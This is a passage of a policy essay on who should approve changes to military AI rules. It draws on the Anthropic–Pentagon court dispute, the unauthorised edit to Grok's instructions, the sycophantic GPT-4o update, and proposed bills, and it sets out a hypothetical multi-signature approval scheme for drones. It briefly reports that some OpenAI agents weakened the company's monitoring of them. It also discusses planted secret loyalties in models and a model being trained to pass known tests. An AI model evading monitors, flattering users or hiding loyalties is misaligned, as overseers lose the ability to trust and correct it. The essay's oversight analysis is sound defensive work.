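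Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao formed the majority in Washington. At the hearing in May, Rao had called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The two judges accepted that Anthropic shapes Claude "with noble intentions" but held that the 2018 law concerns what the company does, not its reasons. They said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, which limits the conflict between the rulings, but the rulings still differ on motive. The majority found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

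The majority's reading could affect limits built into models as well as limits in contracts. A supplier that openly trains a model to refuse some missions could become a supply chain risk if a court treats that training as manipulating the product to deny a function. This is an inference from the majority's reasoning, and the court did not rule on such a case. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". She thought the law required intentionally subversive and deceptive acts.

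The department has a reasonable case. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses. A commander who plans around a tool needs to know that it will remain available. This supports buying from another supplier, which everyone agreed the department could do. It is weaker support for Hegseth's announcement that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, and the department conceded that no statute gave him the power to impose such a ban.

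On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to the petition as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A week later, 17 former officials, including the former national security advisers Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, filed a brief in support. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026) reports their point that no other court can revisit the ruling, because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit exclusive jurisdiction. The petition was apparently still undecided on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case. The full court had reversed rulings in favour of the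 executive in three major cases since 2018. As of early December, it appears not to have decided on the petition.

### An independent check that came second

The designation also had to go through an approval procedure. Before excluding a supplier under Section 3252, the secretary must consult officials, decide in writing that no milder measure would do, and tell Congress which milder measures the department considered. The department's regulations also require a risk assessment by the Under Secretary for Intelligence, who would not normally take part in the contract talks.

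Michael wrote the risk assessment instead, while he was still negotiating with Anthropic. He told the court that a reorganisation had given his office the job, but he did not say that anyone had amended the regulation. The record contained statements that milder measures were unavailable but no discussion of any, and neither did the six identical letters Hegseth sent to congressional committees discuss them. Hegseth announced the result on a Friday, but Michael dated his memo the following Monday, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on the Tuesday.

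Lin held that these failures were serious enough to make the designation unlawful. The D.C. Circuit, applying the 2018 law, was more lenient about the department's failure to give advance notice. The majority considered any error harmless because Anthropic had been able to respond afterwards and had lost.

The decision is a single case and concerned a supplier rather than a rule change, but it provides a rare public record of how an approval procedure inside the Pentagon worked after the person in charge had announced the outcome. An office that reviewed changes to the drones could come under the same pressure. If a president promised to remove the home refusal, the office could write its assessment of the removal the following weekend. The procedure had some value because it left documents that a judge could examine. Lin blocked the designation about three weeks after Hegseth signed it,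 which is quick for a federal court but would be far too slow to stop a coup.

### The models that replaced Claude

In May 2026, the department reached agreements with eight companies to supply AI. Michael said that about 90% of classified work had moved off Anthropic's models by 10 September, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The work on Maven, the Palantir system that soldiers use for intelligence and targeting, had moved months earlier. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, faster than both. He also said that relying on one model had been a mistake.

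Each replacement model also had its own trained rules, and the department doesn't seem to have published a comparison of what the old and new models refuse.

GenAI.mil now offers what Vincent describes as government-tuned versions of commercial models, with Grok and ChatGPT among the latest additions. The public descriptions don't make clear whether "tuned" means fine-tuned weights, different system instructions or looser filters.

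A little is known about who approves these changes. In one precedent, Claude Gov, the supplier trained the model, and the department tested it and decided whether to deploy it. Who approves changes to safety filters depends on the contract, and OpenAI's and Google's terms differ. But Vincent doesn't report who asked for the tuning, what it changed, or whether anyone separate from the people running GenAI.mil approved it. A separate approver may be named in documents that are classified or that reporters haven't described. Without a name or a published procedure, outsiders can't tell whether tuning a model needs separate approval or is part of buying it.

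The department has said more about the political content of the models it buys. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a 20 October memo that implements Trump's 2025 order on "woke AI". The order requires language models that agencies buy to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The memo gives contracting staff templates for telling vendors what to document and for writing the principles into contracts. The department must get enough information from a contractor to judge whether a model complies.

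These rules could help against a hidden loyalty. A model secretly trained to favour one politician would break them, and a contract that required documents about training might make the tampering harder to hide. However, Harper describes rules for purchases and mentions no approval for changes made after delivery. The department would also judge compliance itself, so the rules offer little protection if its own leaders want the loyalty. The rules mostly cover what a model says, so a drone could give neutral answers about politics and still accept an order to fly over parliament.

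### The change to Grok's instructions

On 14 May 2025, Grok began telling users of the social network X about "white genocide" in South Africa, often in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said the next day that someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's system instructions at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said that the change violated its policies and that whoever made it had bypassed the company's existing review process for such changes.

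xAI did not name the person or explain how they had avoided the review. It promised additional checks to stop employees from changing the instructions without review, which suggests that an employee was responsible. It also promised to publish Grok's instructions so that the public could examine them, and to set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock.

This was a silent change of the simplest kind. The company required review, but one person with access could ignore the requirement because no technical control stopped the edit from going live. Users noticed within hours, but only because the new behaviour was so strange and public. If the same person had edited the drones' instructions to accept missions at home, nobody would have seen anything odd to report, because the drones would still have behaved normally abroad.

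The promises did not prevent another incident. In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler in posts on X. xAI attributed this to an update to code that fed instructions to the bot, and said the update had been live for 16 hours. Reviewing the main instructions does little good if other software can add to them. The Pentagon announced an agreement with xAI worth up to $200 million the same month, and a year later soldiers were using Grok on Maven. Nothing public suggests that anyone has made a similar edit to the military versions, which run on separate systems, but the public can't watch those systems as it watched the bot on X.

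AI systems can also make unauthorised changes. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its AI agents had weakened the company's monitoring of them.

### The GPT-4o update that passed review

OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o was almost the reverse of xAI's, because nobody had evaded the review. On 25 April 2025, the company released an update to the model behind ChatGPT that made it flatter users, endorse their doubts and anger, and encourage impulsive decisions. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it early had liked it.

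Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI's release checks did not test for flattery, and the company gave the good scores more weight than the testers' unease. It later called this the wrong decision. It said that several changes to training had combined badly, including a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that limited flattery. OpenAI had not announced the details because it expected the update to be fairly subtle.

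The company first reduced the problem by editing the system instructions, and on 28 April it began restoring the earlier model, which took about a day. It could do this because it still had the old weights and ran the model on its own servers. Had the model been running on drones, any that were out of radio contact would have kept the faulty version until they returned to base.

A rule requiring approval for every update would have stopped the edit to Grok if xAI had enforced it, but it would not have stopped the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI had approved. A tester with the power to hold that release because of a bad feeling about it might have helped. OpenAI later moved some way towards this when it said it would block launches over concerns about a model's behaviour even if the metrics looked good.

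## Who should have to approve a change

OpenAI's uneasy testers lacked the power to hold back a change. That power could go to military commanders, civilian defence officials, the supplier, legislators, courts or independent technical auditors, but the candidates who know most about a change often depend on the people who want it.

| Candidate | What they know | What they could block | Whom they answer to | How they could fail |
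|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commanders | The mission, and how the system behaves in the field | Updates to their own units | The chain of command | They may want the change, or obey someone who does |
| Civilian defence officials | Policy, law and the terms of the original approval | Any change that goes through the ministry | The minister and the head of government | A leader can replace those who refuse |
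| Supplier | The training data and both versions of the model | Changes that need its staff or tools | Owners, customers and regulators | An insider plants a loyalty, or the company uses its veto as leverage |
| Legislators | Little about the system, more about the political danger | Money and legal authority | Voters and their parties | A majority waves through its own leader's changes, or opponents stall sound ones |
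| Courts | The law, and whatever the parties tell them | Unlawful changes, if someone brings a case | Higher courts and the constitution | They act slowly and may hear only one side |
| Independent auditors | Test results, if they get access | Nothing, unless a law or contract requires their signature | Whoever hires them | The client picks a lenient auditor or cuts off access |

If the head of government openly orders the removal of the hypothetical drones' home refusal, the commander and the defence official work for the person who gave the order. An auditor can confirm that the update does what the order describes, but nobody disputes that. Only the supplier, the legislature and the courts are outside the chain of command. But if an engineer at the supplier disguises the removal as a navigation fix, legislators and judges will see paperwork about navigation and have no reason to object.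 An auditor with the old weights and the new training data has a better chance of noticing. It therefore makes sense to pair a technical examiner with someone the head of government can't dismiss.

Suppliers are better placed to approve changes than to police missions. Forethought doubts that companies can police what governments do with AI, partly because contracts often forbid them to keep any data. But a company that has to train the new weights will know about every change to them. For example, Anthropic couldn't read soldiers' prompts, but nobody could update Claude without a new model from the company. Suppliers lack this advantage when the military edits the system instructions itself or can fine-tune the weights without help. A supplier's veto also doesn't protect against the supplier's own leaders.

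Secrecy restricts some possible approvers more than others. Members of the US Congress and federal judges can see classified information because of their office. Auditors need a security clearance, which the executive branch can refuse or withdraw, so a defence department that disliked an auditor's findings could end the audit without responding to them.

The US constitution also limits who can hold a veto. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress can't overturn an executive decision by a vote of one chamber. It has to pass a law, which the president can veto. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the court held that Congress can't give executive powers to the head of its own audit office, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), because Congress can remove that person. Courts would therefore probably strike down a requirement that a cross-party congressional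 committee approve each change to American drones, and the GAO could inspect changes but not block them. Congress could still pass a law forbidding the armed forces from fielding a changed weapon until it meets certain conditions.

A court could review rule changes in secret before they take effect, as the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court does with requests for surveillance. An ordinary court has to wait until somebody sues, and nobody can sue over a change they don't know about. The surveillance court is only a partly encouraging precedent, because it usually hears just the government's side and has granted the great majority of requests.

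Commanders should still be able to tighten the rules on the spot, but the case for letting one loosen them alone is much weaker.

### What the coup researchers recommend

Davidson and colleagues want to divide control over military AI, mainly over its orders rather than its software. They suggest two designs. A military could keep its normal chain of command and put each junior officer in charge of a small group of autonomous weapons, so that a general could use a large force only by going through many subordinates. Alternatively, large groups of weapons could act together, but several people would have to approve their orders. A larger change in strategic objectives would need more approvers, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders.

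The design with junior officers divides command, but if every group of drones runs the same model, one update still changes them all.

Requiring more approvers for larger changes works well for rule changes too. Moving the drones' patrol line by a few kilometres might need one signature, while letting them operate at home would need several, even if each edit changed only one line. The court veto is harder to adapt. A judge can check an order to fire on a crowd against the law, but deleting a refusal may not be unlawful in itself, and the ministry can always point to an innocent use such as flood rescue.

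Davidson and colleagues also propose sharing the full model specification of a military system with several independent groups, including expert bodies, officials and legislators from all major parties. The public would get a redacted version, and auditors would check that the redactions were justified. A legislator could then ask why the sentence about home soil had disappeared from the latest draft. Sharing the specification wouldn't help if someone retrained the model without changing the specification, but they also want developers to publish evidence of how closely their models follow it.

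Their other main proposal is to write contracts that let both the company and the government veto particularly dangerous projects or deployments. They consider this promising because contracts are fairly easy to put in place. The Anthropic dispute, which came later, suggests that a contractual veto may last only until the government finds a supplier with looser terms.

Davidson and colleagues would go further for a single national AI project, such as the fictional Prometheus. The legislature might have to approve appointments to the top posts and perhaps some high-stakes decisions, and allied governments could share oversight. Their precedent for shared decisions is the Quebec Agreement, under which the United States, Britain and Canada managed nuclear weapons development through a joint committee. Few countries would let an ally block an urgent change to their own drones, but shared oversight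 might suit weapons that several countries buy together.

Forethought's 2026 proposals put more weight on legislation. They call for laws that make autonomous weapons harder to use against domestic opponents, perhaps by requiring several people to authorise an action, capping the force one person can command, or confining weapons to set areas. Forethought would also have agencies keep comprehensive logs of their AI use and treat them as federal records. Software would flag suspicious behaviour by AI systems, ideally to something like the surveillance court or a congressional committee. The GAO would get more capacity to audit AI in national security, and whistleblowers in secret programmes would find it easier to speak to Congress.

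The oversight measures would inform people about a change without letting them veto it, so they fit the American constitution better than a committee with a veto would. They work only if the committee can understand the information it receives. So Forethought wants lawmakers and judges to learn to use AI themselves, because an automated executive branch could otherwise outpace them. It also prefers safeguards that don't slow adoption much, because a democracy has to survive foreign competition too.

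### The argument for state control

Some critics think outsiders already have too much influence over military AI. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, argue that the state should control the rules of the systems it uses and be able to replace any supplier. A company with no formal authority over an army can still narrow its options by training refusals into a model, changing the model's behaviour in an update, or threatening to withdraw. Over time, officers may plan around the supplier's limits. None of this requires bad intentions, and Wei and Shu see it as the ordinary result of buying a commercial product for military work.

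They define decision sovereignty as a state's control over six parts of an AI-supported decision. Two of these directly concern rule changes. Control over versions means deciding when to upgrade a model, restore an earlier one or switch to another. Control over constraints means deciding what the system refuses and when it must refer a question to someone senior. The other four are the allocation of tasks between models, audit records, final approval of any action, and policy on how AI outputs may inform operations.

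In their design, the supplier's model only produces analysis. State-owned software checks the analysis against the state's rules, records which version of the model produced it, and passes it to people who may act on it. For the drones, this would mean writing the home refusal into the ministry's own software instead of relying on the supplier's weights. Inspectors could then read the rule and check its fingerprint, and the engineer could no longer remove it by retraining the model. The ministry could also change suppliers without losing the rule. Davidson and colleagues also recommend buying from several suppliers, as a defence against secret loyalties, so the two proposals overlap even though their aims differ.

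But the same design makes the rule easier for the ministry to delete. One technician acting on one order might be able to remove a line from the ministry's software, whereas removing a trained refusal takes data, expertise and often the supplier's help. Wei and Shu's definition gives control to "a state or authorized military institution" without dividing it between branches of government. If a president commands the armed forces, can dismiss officials who object and can replace any company that refuses, "the state" may in practice mean the president. US policy already leans this way, since the June 2026 memorandum doesn't specify which federal official must approve a supplier's changes.

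An elected leader has a better claim than a company's chief executive to decide what a lawful weapon may do, because voters can remove the leader but have no say over the company. This is a good reason to deny suppliers the last word on military rules, but it doesn't justify giving it to one official. The ministry could own the software and still need consent from outside the executive branch before loosening its rules. A supplier's veto is harder to maintain if the ministry can respond to a refusal by changing suppliers. Even then, the refusal would cause a delay and might alert other people.

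Wei and Shu offer a conceptual argument and no experiments. They describe a public version of a proprietary design but keep its inner workings secret, so readers can't judge how well it would work. Their design assumes that a model's output can't trigger force directly. That assumption doesn't hold for drones that select targets without a radio link, which would need to carry the state's rules on board.

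### A legal floor

A government could also try to make some rules impossible for any approver to change. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents in government and other high-stakes settings should be loyal to the people they work for but refuse to break the law, above all the core parts of constitutional and criminal law. A president could send law-following drones on any lawful mission, but the drones would refuse to fire on a peaceful protest, no matter who had approved the order.

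Training alone can't guarantee a legal floor, because someone could retrain the drones. The floor also needs a statute that forbids the armed forces to field an agent without it. An official who approved removing the floor would then be breaking the law, and technicians told to load the update would have a clear reason to refuse.

Forethought supports the idea but considers several questions open. Somebody has to decide which laws the systems must follow, in which settings the requirement applies, and how a system should judge whether an action would probably be illegal. Forethought's more modest alternative would require only that AI systems not help undermine the constitutional order, although it accepts that this is also hard to assess.

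The law may also permit a lot. US law lets the president use federal troops against an insurrection, so law-following drones might accept a mission at home that the current refusal would block. Davidson and colleagues add that people may not trust AI to follow the spirit of the law and may train it to follow the letter instead. A leader with exclusive access to a very capable AI adviser could then look for a loophole that human soldiers would never have taken seriously.

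The hardest problem is deciding who interprets the law. Suppose the US president declares that a crowd outside Congress is an insurrection. If American drones are designed to follow the executive branch's interpretation of the law, the president effectively decides whether they may attack. An executive order of February 2025 already binds the executive branch to the president's and attorney general's interpretations of the law. If the drones must instead wait for a court to rule, they may do nothing for several days, which might be all the time a plotter needs.

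Davidson and colleagues consider several ways of settling ambiguous cases and find problems with all of them. An AI system trained to follow the intentions of a rule's writers would give those writers too much power, because they could have intentions that nobody else could find in the text. A system that interpreted the text for itself might act on an unforeseen loophole.

Training AI systems to follow the rulings of an appointed committee, much as courts interpret the law for everyone else, would be more natural, but the committee could stage a coup if superhuman AI systems were in wide use and deferred to it fully. Courts don't have that power today. If a country's supreme court baselessly claimed the right to make laws and run the government, the army would be unlikely to support it, but drones trained to defer to the court would obey.

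The same danger would arise if one board both approved changes and interpreted the existing rules. The board could leave the drones' software untouched and rule that a crowd of protesters counted as a foreign invasion. Separating the two jobs would make this harder. Davidson and colleagues suggest that AI systems could instead predict what a committee would say if its members were acting in good faith, but they admit that this approach is less well defined.

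They are more confident about testing. Before relying on a set of rules, they would spend a great deal of effort and computing power looking for cases where it fails, including absurd ones. An approver could ask to see the results of such tests on the drones' home refusal, with cases such as a disputed election, a contested declaration of insurrection and two people who both claim to be president.

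### What the developers' published rules cover

Some of the rules that approvers would have to judge are already public. But Anthropic wrote its published constitution for its mainline, general-access Claude models and doesn't set out there which rules its specialised models follow, so the constitution is a poor guide to how a government version behaves.

The constitution never allows the models it covers to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate power. Anthropic asks Claude to judge legitimacy by whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, remains accountable and acts openly. A human approver could usefully ask the same questions. A president who lost an election and then secretly removed the drones' refusal to operate at home would fail on all three.

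OpenAI's Model Spec covers government use more broadly. The late 2025 version opens with principles that the company applies to all deployments of its models, apparently including military ones. One principle is that nobody should use the models for war crimes or mass surveillance. But a principle that guides company policy doesn't necessarily mean the models are trained to refuse such uses.

Anthropic and OpenAI decide for themselves when to revise Claude's constitution and the Model Spec. Where people disagree about Claude's safety, the constitution gives the final say to Anthropic's official decision-making processes. Anthropic says it has internal mechanisms to prevent those processes from training Claude in harmful ways, and it wants to make them easier for outsiders to trust. It also collects comments on the constitution from Claude models. OpenAI publishes new versions of the Model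 Spec so that anyone can compare them with the old ones.

Publication gives outsiders a chance to object, but neither company needs their consent. Publication also meets only part of what Davidson and colleagues recommend for military systems. A legislator who has read both public documents still doesn't know what instructions the Pentagon has added to a model on a classified network, or what "government-tuned" means for the models on GenAI.mil.

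### Measures before Congress

Congress has considered several bills on military AI in 2026. Of the main proposals, only the Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill might require approval for a later change to a weapon. The others require approval before deployment, human control over each use of force, or reports.

Liang reports that the committee's bill would write the review process from Directive 3000.09 into statute. If the final text keeps the directive's clause on weapons that change substantially, the Pentagon could no longer drop that requirement on its own. But the approvers would still work for the department, and the clause might not cover a change to whose orders the drones obey. The bill would also require records of how a system selected its targets and a repository of failures and near misses. Both would mostly help investigators after an incident.

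Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, and no defence official could approve a change that broke the ban. The bill also lists a section on an "artificial intelligence functional bill of materials", or parts list. If that list included the weights, instructions and filters, an approver could more easily see which of them an update replaced.

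The bill's prospects are uncertain. On 14 July, a Senate motion to begin considering it failed, with 50 votes in favour and 46 against, because it needed 60 (LegiScan, *US SB4784*, 2026). Congress was still working on the annual defence bill in early December. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, sees the House and Senate versions partly as an effort to check the Pentagon's power over policy, so some members may be open to stricter rules on changes.

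Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, would give Congress a larger role. The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill she introduced on 2 June, would require a senior defence official to give written approval for each high-consequence use of AI before deployment. The official would have to rank at least as high as an under secretary or the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The requirement would cover autonomous weapons, some cyber operations and software that recommends targets, including tools that Directive 3000.09 leaves out.

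Gillibrand's bill would also ban autonomous weapons, with exceptions such as supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks. To field any other autonomous weapon, the department would need Congress to pass a joint resolution naming the system and its authorised missions. The permission would expire after three years. This procedure avoids the problem in *Chadha* because a joint resolution goes to the president, as a bill does.

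Under the bill, the hypothetical drones would need a joint resolution if they were American and chose their own targets. A resolution authorising attacks on armoured vehicles abroad would not cover missions at home. But the bill doesn't expressly require a new resolution for software changes, and deleting the drones' refusal to act at home wouldn't change their authorised missions. For the excepted weapons, the defence secretary would send Congress a certification 30 days before fielding them, listing any substantial modifications since an earlier certification. The secretary would have to report changes only when submitting a new certification.

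The same bill would make suppliers of the most powerful models report tampering with training data, system instructions, safety filters or update mechanisms to the department within 72 hours of discovering it. Congress would be told within a week after the department was. Suppliers would have to report an edit like the one made to Grok's instructions in May 2025 if it affected a model they provided to the Pentagon. They probably wouldn't have to report a change that the defence secretary had authorised, because the bill is aimed at poisoning, manipulation and unauthorised alteration.

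Gillibrand has also joined Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, on a narrower bill that would require only reports. According to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026), companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more would have to tell the department who can access their models' weights and training, and confirm at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate. They would also have to report thefts of weights within 72 hours, and serious vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour within seven days.

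This could help to catch the engineer, because a record of who had access to the weights would show who could have changed them. It would do little about a change that the department's leaders ordered, because they would receive the reports. The Senate committee's defence bill contains a section with almost the same title, so the proposal could become law as part of that bill.

The 2026 defence act created two bodies that could set up an approval process for changes to military AI without further legislation. One is the AI Futures Steering Committee, through which senior Pentagon officials will make policy on advanced AI, according to LawAI. The other, according to ARI's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, is a team set up under Section 1533 to write mandatory assessment and oversight requirements for the department's AI models. ARI is an advocacy group that lobbied for that section. The team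 could require separate approval for changes to a model's rules, but it would be writing requirements for its own department, and a later defence secretary could probably relax them.

Several other bills focus on who is responsible for a weapon. The U.S. Senate's *S. 4682* (2026), by Mark Kelly of Arizona, would set requirements for human judgement when autonomous weapons use force, and the committee borrowed heavily from that bill. Adam Schiff's proposal, the U.S. Senate's *HALO Act Text* (2026), provides for individuals to be accountable for each system it covers. Its safety requirements apply whenever the department "designs, tests, develops, procures, deploys, or uses" such a system. The list doesn't include modifying a system, although a lawyer could argue that an update counts as development.

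In the House, the *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026) would require the department to identify the people who authorise, supervise and end each use of force. For the first five years, those people would also have to check targets against a source other than AI. These requirements control how a weapon is used, so a commander could meet all of them with drones whose home refusal someone had deleted.

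## How a separate approval could be enforced, and what it would cost

Suppose an officer asks the ministry to remove the home refusal from the hypothetical drones so they can search for people stranded by a flood. The request is probably honest, but a plotter could submit one with the same wording.

No military appears to have a full approval process for rule changes to AI weapons. The process described here and the drones are both hypothetical, but the US Air Force already uses several parts of the process for the software in its nuclear weapons.

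### One change from request to release

The officer first writes down the purpose of the change, which is a ten-day camera search of three flooded valleys. The search doesn't need weapons, so the ministry can allow unarmed flights over those valleys for the ten days and keep the home refusal everywhere else.

The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Certification Program* (2020) has a similar first step. A programme manager who thinks a modification could affect a nuclear system's certification writes an impact statement. Offices outside the programme, including the Air Force Safety Center, then decide what the programme has to prove. If they find that no work is necessary, they tell the manager so in a letter. Directive 3000.09 doesn't require such a record for small modifications. The process is weak because it relies on the manager to notice and report a possible effect. The engineer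 with the navigation fix would report nothing, so the ministry should require a statement for every update, even if it is only one line long.

The ministry then compares the old and new rules. For the instructions and mission settings, someone can read two short texts side by side. For the weights, testers have to run both versions through the same missions and look for differences. Experiments suggest this will catch some changes and miss others.

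Under the Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020), testers rebuild the program from its source code and check that the result matches the developer's file bit for bit. A match shows that the file was built from the source code they read. An AI model's weights have no readable source code. The nearest equivalent would be to repeat the training on the same data, but two large training runs rarely produce identical weights.

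The manual also counts configuration files, scripts and data files as software when they affect how a weapon operates. If the ministry adopted that definition, an edit to the drones' instructions would clearly need approval, whereas it is uncertain whether Directive 3000.09 requires it.

Next, someone outside the programme grades the change by its possible consequences. The Air Force has three grades of check for nuclear software, and its Safety Center decides which one applies. The lightest is for updates that don't touch the critical code, and the developer's own team can run it. For the middle grade, an independent team checks that the software works, assuming any faults are accidental. The strictest check also looks for sabotage. Changes to the drones could have similar grades of check. Better recognition of a tank they may already attack would get the lightest check, and a new target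 class would get the middle one. Any loosening of the home refusal, including the flood request, would get the strictest.

If the change requires training, the people who wrote the new rule shouldn't train the model. Davidson and colleagues would divide the work among four teams so that no one controls every stage. The first writes the specification, and the second writes general software for turning any specification into training examples. The third uses that software to produce examples for this specification, and the fourth trains the model. People on different teams could still conspire, and the division would slow the work. Training a new version could also take longer than the flood lasts, so a ministry that expects rescue missions should build a narrow exception into the drones before it needs one.

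An independent team then tests the result. The Air Force's nuclear testers work for a different company or agency from the developer, and they keep their tests secret. Their fault reports don't reveal which test found the fault. If they see signs of sabotage, they report directly to the Safety Center. A former tester can't join the developer's team on the same programme for at least three years. Secrecy would matter even more for the drones, because a developer who knew the tests could train the model to pass them. The testers might check that the drones refuse orders for an armed flight over one of the valleys, a flight over a fourth valley, and an unarmed search on the eleventh day.

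If the update passes, the approvers sign it. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The ministry gives keys to five people and requires signatures from three of them. Each signature covers the fingerprints of the weights, instructions and filters together, so nobody can combine an approved model with unapproved instructions. It also covers an expiry date and the outer limits of the mission settings. Units can redraw their patrol lines every day within those limits without asking anyone.

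Finally, a chip in each drone checks the signatures and loads only versions with three valid ones. Many phones make a similar check when they start up. The Air Force manual requires nuclear systems to verify their software before running it, and to treat loading as failed until they receive confirmation that it worked. If someone alters the code while it is running, the system must return to a safe state.

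The chip also needs a protected list of the approvers' keys. If a technician could replace all five with keys belonging to the president's office, that office could provide every required signature. Changes to the list should therefore get the strictest check, and the ministry would need an independent inspection of the chips.

| Step | What exists already | What is hypothetical |
|---|---|---|
| Written purpose | Impact statements for nuclear systems | A statement for every update to the drones |
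| Comparison of rules | Bit-for-bit checks of nuclear software, and research on comparing AI models | Routine comparison of what a weapon refuses |
| Grading by consequence | Three grades of check for nuclear software | Grades based on what the drones will do, refuse or obey |
| Separate training teams | A proposal by Davidson and colleagues | Their use for a military model |
| Independent tests | Secret tests of critical nuclear software | Secret tests of the drones' refusals |
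| Several signatures | Digital signatures, one of the methods the Air Force accepts for protecting nuclear software in transit | Three signatures from five approvers |
| Hardware check | Verification before nuclear software runs | Drones that reject any version without three signatures |

### How many approvers should sign

Suppose each of the five approvers has a 10% chance of being suborned, meaning that somebody has bribed, threatened or persuaded them to sign a bad change. Suppose also that these chances are independent, so that knowing about one approver reveals nothing about the others. If the rule requires *k* signatures, a bad change gets through when at least *k* approvers are suborned:

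*P*(*k*) = Σ C(5, *j*) × 0.1^*j* × 0.9^(5−*j*), summed from *j* = *k* to 5

C(5, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* people from five. For three signatures, the sum is 0.0081 + 0.00045 + 0.00001, or about 0.86%.

Requiring more signatures also makes it harder to approve a good change. If each of the five approvers is available 90% of the time, again independently, the ministry can get three signatures 99% of the time but all five only 59% of the time.

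The third column of the table adds a 5% chance that all five approvers answer to one person who wants the bad change. For three signatures, the risk becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086, or about 5.8%.

| Signatures needed | Risk of a bad approval, all independent | Risk with a 5% chance of a shared boss | Chance that enough approvers are available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 44% | More than 99.9% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 12.7% | More than 99.9% |
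| 3 | 0.86% | 5.8% | 99% |
| 4 | 0.046% | 5.0% | 92% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% | 59% |

If the approvers are independent, requiring five signatures instead of three makes a bad approval more than 800 times less likely. If they might share a boss, the two extra signatures reduce the risk only from 5.8% to 5.0%, and the ministry would be unable to approve anything on about two days in five.

Independence therefore matters more than the number of approvers. With three signatures required, halving the chance of a shared boss would cut the risk from 5.8% to 3.3%, while halving each approver's own chance of being suborned would cut it only to 5.1%. These probabilities are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but reducing the chance of a shared boss helps more whenever a shared boss is much more likely than all three approvers being suborned separately.

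The 10% can't be reduced to zero, however carefully the ministry chooses its approvers. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist who studies nuclear security, told Stanford News (2017) that even the best background checks are not fully reliable. He compared them to snapshots, because people change.

Sagan also argued, in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, that adding guards at nuclear sites can make them less secure, partly because each extra guard might help an attacker. The first row of the table shows the same effect for approvers, where the risk of one being suborned is 10% with a single approver but 41% if any one of five can approve a change alone. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replies that a larger force also makes it possible to require two people for critical tasks. Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule. The two arguments are compatible,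 because extra approvers help only if a change needs approval from several of them.

Sagan's other two worries are that guards may leave the work to one another, and that the extra protection may encourage everyone to take bigger risks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a simple security system with increasing numbers of guards in *How a System Backfires*, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. The drones' approvers could easily leave the work to one another. If all five received the same 200-page test report, each might skim it and assume that a colleague had read the appendix.

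Three honest approvers could sign the engineer's navigation fix in this way because they would share one source of evidence, even if they had no boss in common. One approver should therefore see the training data, another should get results from a separate test team, and a third should talk to the officers who will use the update. The ministry could also test the approvers, adapting a proposal by Davidson and colleagues to test a developer's defences by having a team try to plant secret loyalties. If such a team submitted 20 harmless-looking bad updates a year and the approvers signed four, the ministry would have measured a 20% rate of honest mistakes.

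Even the Air Force's independence rules allow developers and nuclear testers within the government to answer to the same head of a major command or agency, though they can't share managers at lower levels. Approvers from outside the chain of command would reduce the risk that comes from having a shared superior.

### Comparisons with nuclear weapons

The best-known nuclear safeguard is the two-person rule. The Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept (TPC)* bars any lone person from having unrestricted access to a nuclear explosive. Sometimes the equipment enforces the rule. A Titan II missile would launch only if two keys turned at the same time, and the switches were too far apart for one person to turn both (Wellerstein 2018, *Two-man rule*). Requiring three signatures applies the same idea to software.

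The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013) also bars anyone with access to secret information about bypassing a weapon's protections from serving on a two-person team that could reach the weapon. Similarly, an engineer who knows how to defeat the drones' signature check shouldn't hold one of the five keys.

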